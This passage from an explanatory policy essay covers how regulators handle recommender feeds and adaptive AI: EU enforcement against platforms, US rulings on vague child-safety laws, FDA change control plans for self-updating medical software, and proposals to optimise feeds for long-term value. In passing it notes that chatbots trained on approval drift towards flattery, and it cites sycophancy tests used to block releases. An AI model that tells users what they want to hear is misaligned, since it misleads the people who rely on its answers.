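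None of these findings is final. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The companies can reply or offer commitments, though in September a Commission spokesperson said there was "nothing satisfactory on the table" (Eunews, 2026). If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission took about 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a decision in its case against X. At that pace, decisions on the three sets of findings would come in July 2027, December 2027 and April 2028, before any appeals.

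Courts may overturn the findings in those appeals. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that a company must be able to foresee what the law requires before an authority can punish it. The DSA does not define addictive design or mention autoplay, and he doubts that anyone could have derived "autoplay must be disabled by default" from a duty to reduce systemic risks. He doesn't dispute the harm, but he thinks the Commission should first consult the public and publish guidelines under Article 35(3).

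In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code was too vague to enforce. The provision barred companies from using children's data in ways that caused them "material detriment", and the court held that it was unclear because a business could not tell whether it covered lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026), an attorney who had filed a brief supporting the code, nevertheless sees the court's recent decisions as a guide to writing laws that will last.

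The same court had upheld most of SB 976 six months earlier. That law regulates a specific mechanism, and a judge can check whether a feed uses a teenager's data. The code was written around a harm that nobody had said how to measure. An enforceable rule against personalisation is therefore easier to write than one against the damage personalisation does, even though the damage is the reason for both. The problem would be worse for civic discourse, which Article 34 also covers. All three sets of findings on recommenders concern users' wellbeing, where medical diagnoses and hours of lost sleep can at least serve as evidence.

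### Medical software that may learn within limits

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the AI-based medical software it had authorised typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. Locked algorithms are easy to review but can't improve from experience, and makers had to apply again to update one significantly. The FDA proposed reviewing such updates in advance. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022, and makers no longer need a new application for a change that follows an approved plan.

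The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 describes the three parts of such a "predetermined change control plan":

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, and states whether people or the software itself will carry them out.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results it must achieve.
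- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

One of the examples in the 2019 paper is software for intensive care that watches a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it on new records so that it raises fewer false alarms. The plan allows this as long as the software does not get worse at detecting real episodes. With invented figures, two retrained versions might compare with the present one like this:

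| Version | Real episodes detected | False alarms per day | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 90% | 40 | In use |
| First retrained version | 92% | 30 | The maker may release it |
| Second retrained version | 84% | 10 | The maker may not release it |

Nurses might well prefer the second retrained version because it is much quieter. If the maker trained the software on their approval, it could drift towards being quieter, as chatbots drift towards flattery. The plan prevents this by setting a limit that applies however much nurses approve. The plan also limits what the software is for. If the maker wanted to claim that the software could predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the FDA would have to review it again.

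Even this test has a feedback loop. When an alarm brings a nurse in time, the patient may never deteriorate, and the record will look like a false alarm. Software retrained on such records would learn not to sound the alarm in cases where it had helped. A good protocol has to specify how the maker will label these cases.

The EU's AI Act contains both ideas for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence "input for future operations". Article 43(4) lets such a system change without a new assessment if the provider set out the changes in advance. Neither provision applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported that month.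 They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as policing and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15(4) leaves a gap because it applies only to systems that "continue to learn". Chicago's list applied a fixed model to a growing record of arrests, so it could have had a feedback loop without continuing to learn. A similar system in Europe might fall outside the rule, although the Act restricts crime prediction in other ways. The rule does not cover social media feeds at all. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large platforms to the high-risk list, but the final law left them out.

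### Whether the medical model could work for feeds

A platform could write a change control plan for its feed. The plan might allow daily retraining on users' clicks, as long as no new version increased the share of hostile posts or of weight-loss videos shown to minors. The company would try each version on a small group first and restore the old one if it failed. An auditor could check the records, as inspectors can for medical devices. OpenAI has voluntarily taken a step in this direction by promising to block releases that fail its sycophancy tests.

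The difficulty lies in choosing what to test. Doctors can usually agree afterwards whether a patient became unstable, but people disagree about whether a feed has damaged public debate, and about how much hostility a healthy debate contains. A limit on hostile posts also tests what the feed shows, not what it does to people. The effect on people is much harder to test for, because it is small. The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. A standard formula gives the number of people a test needs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations:

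people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.03, about 17,400 people in each group would have to answer a survey. A large platform could manage this a few times a year, but not for a model it retrains every day.

Even with a good test, rankings would differ from patient monitors in two further ways. First, one patient's monitor has little effect on the next patient, but a ranking that everyone uses can change what publishers and politicians post, and a trial on some users can't show that change. Second, someone has to approve the plan, and a government agency that set the permitted share of hostile political posts would be regulating speech. In the United States, a court would probably strike the limit down.

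The medical model therefore suits narrow harms with a measurable outcome, such as long runs of weight-loss videos in a teenager's feed. For polarisation, regulators could use the same procedure, requiring companies to state in advance what they will measure and to publish the results, but they would have no agreed threshold for passing.

### Designing for long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 proposals rely on that kind of procedure. Its experts object to blanket rules against personalisation because chronological feeds reward accounts that behave like spammers, and because a service where users don't follow anyone can't build a feed from followed accounts. They also argue that a ban discards good designs along with bad ones. They want platforms to optimise instead for long-term user value, meaning what people still find worthwhile after months of use.

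The institute argues that a survey answer, a purchase or a long comment is better evidence of what someone wants than a like or passive scrolling. But comments can also mislead, as they did under Facebook's 2018 formula.

The proposals would require platforms to publish the data and weights their recommenders use, and the metrics they use to judge long-term value and their own product teams. Publishing the product-team metrics is an unusual requirement, but a useful one, because outsiders could see if a company announced a healthier goal for its feed while still rewarding its engineers for raising time spent. Publishing the weights, however, would also help people game the ranking.

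Platforms would also have to run continuous "holdout" experiments, in which the company exempts a group of users from all design changes for at least 12 months and compares them with everyone else. A platform may change its feed dozens of times a year, and each change can look harmless in a two-week test. The holdout measures their combined effect. The company would publish the overall results, and an independent auditor would check them.

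However, a holdout measures the effect of what engineers changed. If the held-back feed keeps learning from clicks, both groups have an adaptive system, and comparing them can't measure the harm that adaptation does in both. To measure that harm, the platform would need another group whose feed doesn't learn. Long-term value to users also leaves out a feed's effect on the public sphere. In its advice for countries outside the United States, the institute partly allows for this by recommending that platforms measure and disclose total harm to groups at risk.

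The institute would make a feed designed for long-term value the default for minors. A platform that does not know enough about what has long-term value for minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed by default. This would give companies that want to keep personalising minors' feeds a commercial reason to find out what those feeds do to teenagers. American courts might find "long-term value" as vague as "material detriment", although a requirement to disclose a metric is easier to enforce than a requirement to meet a standard.
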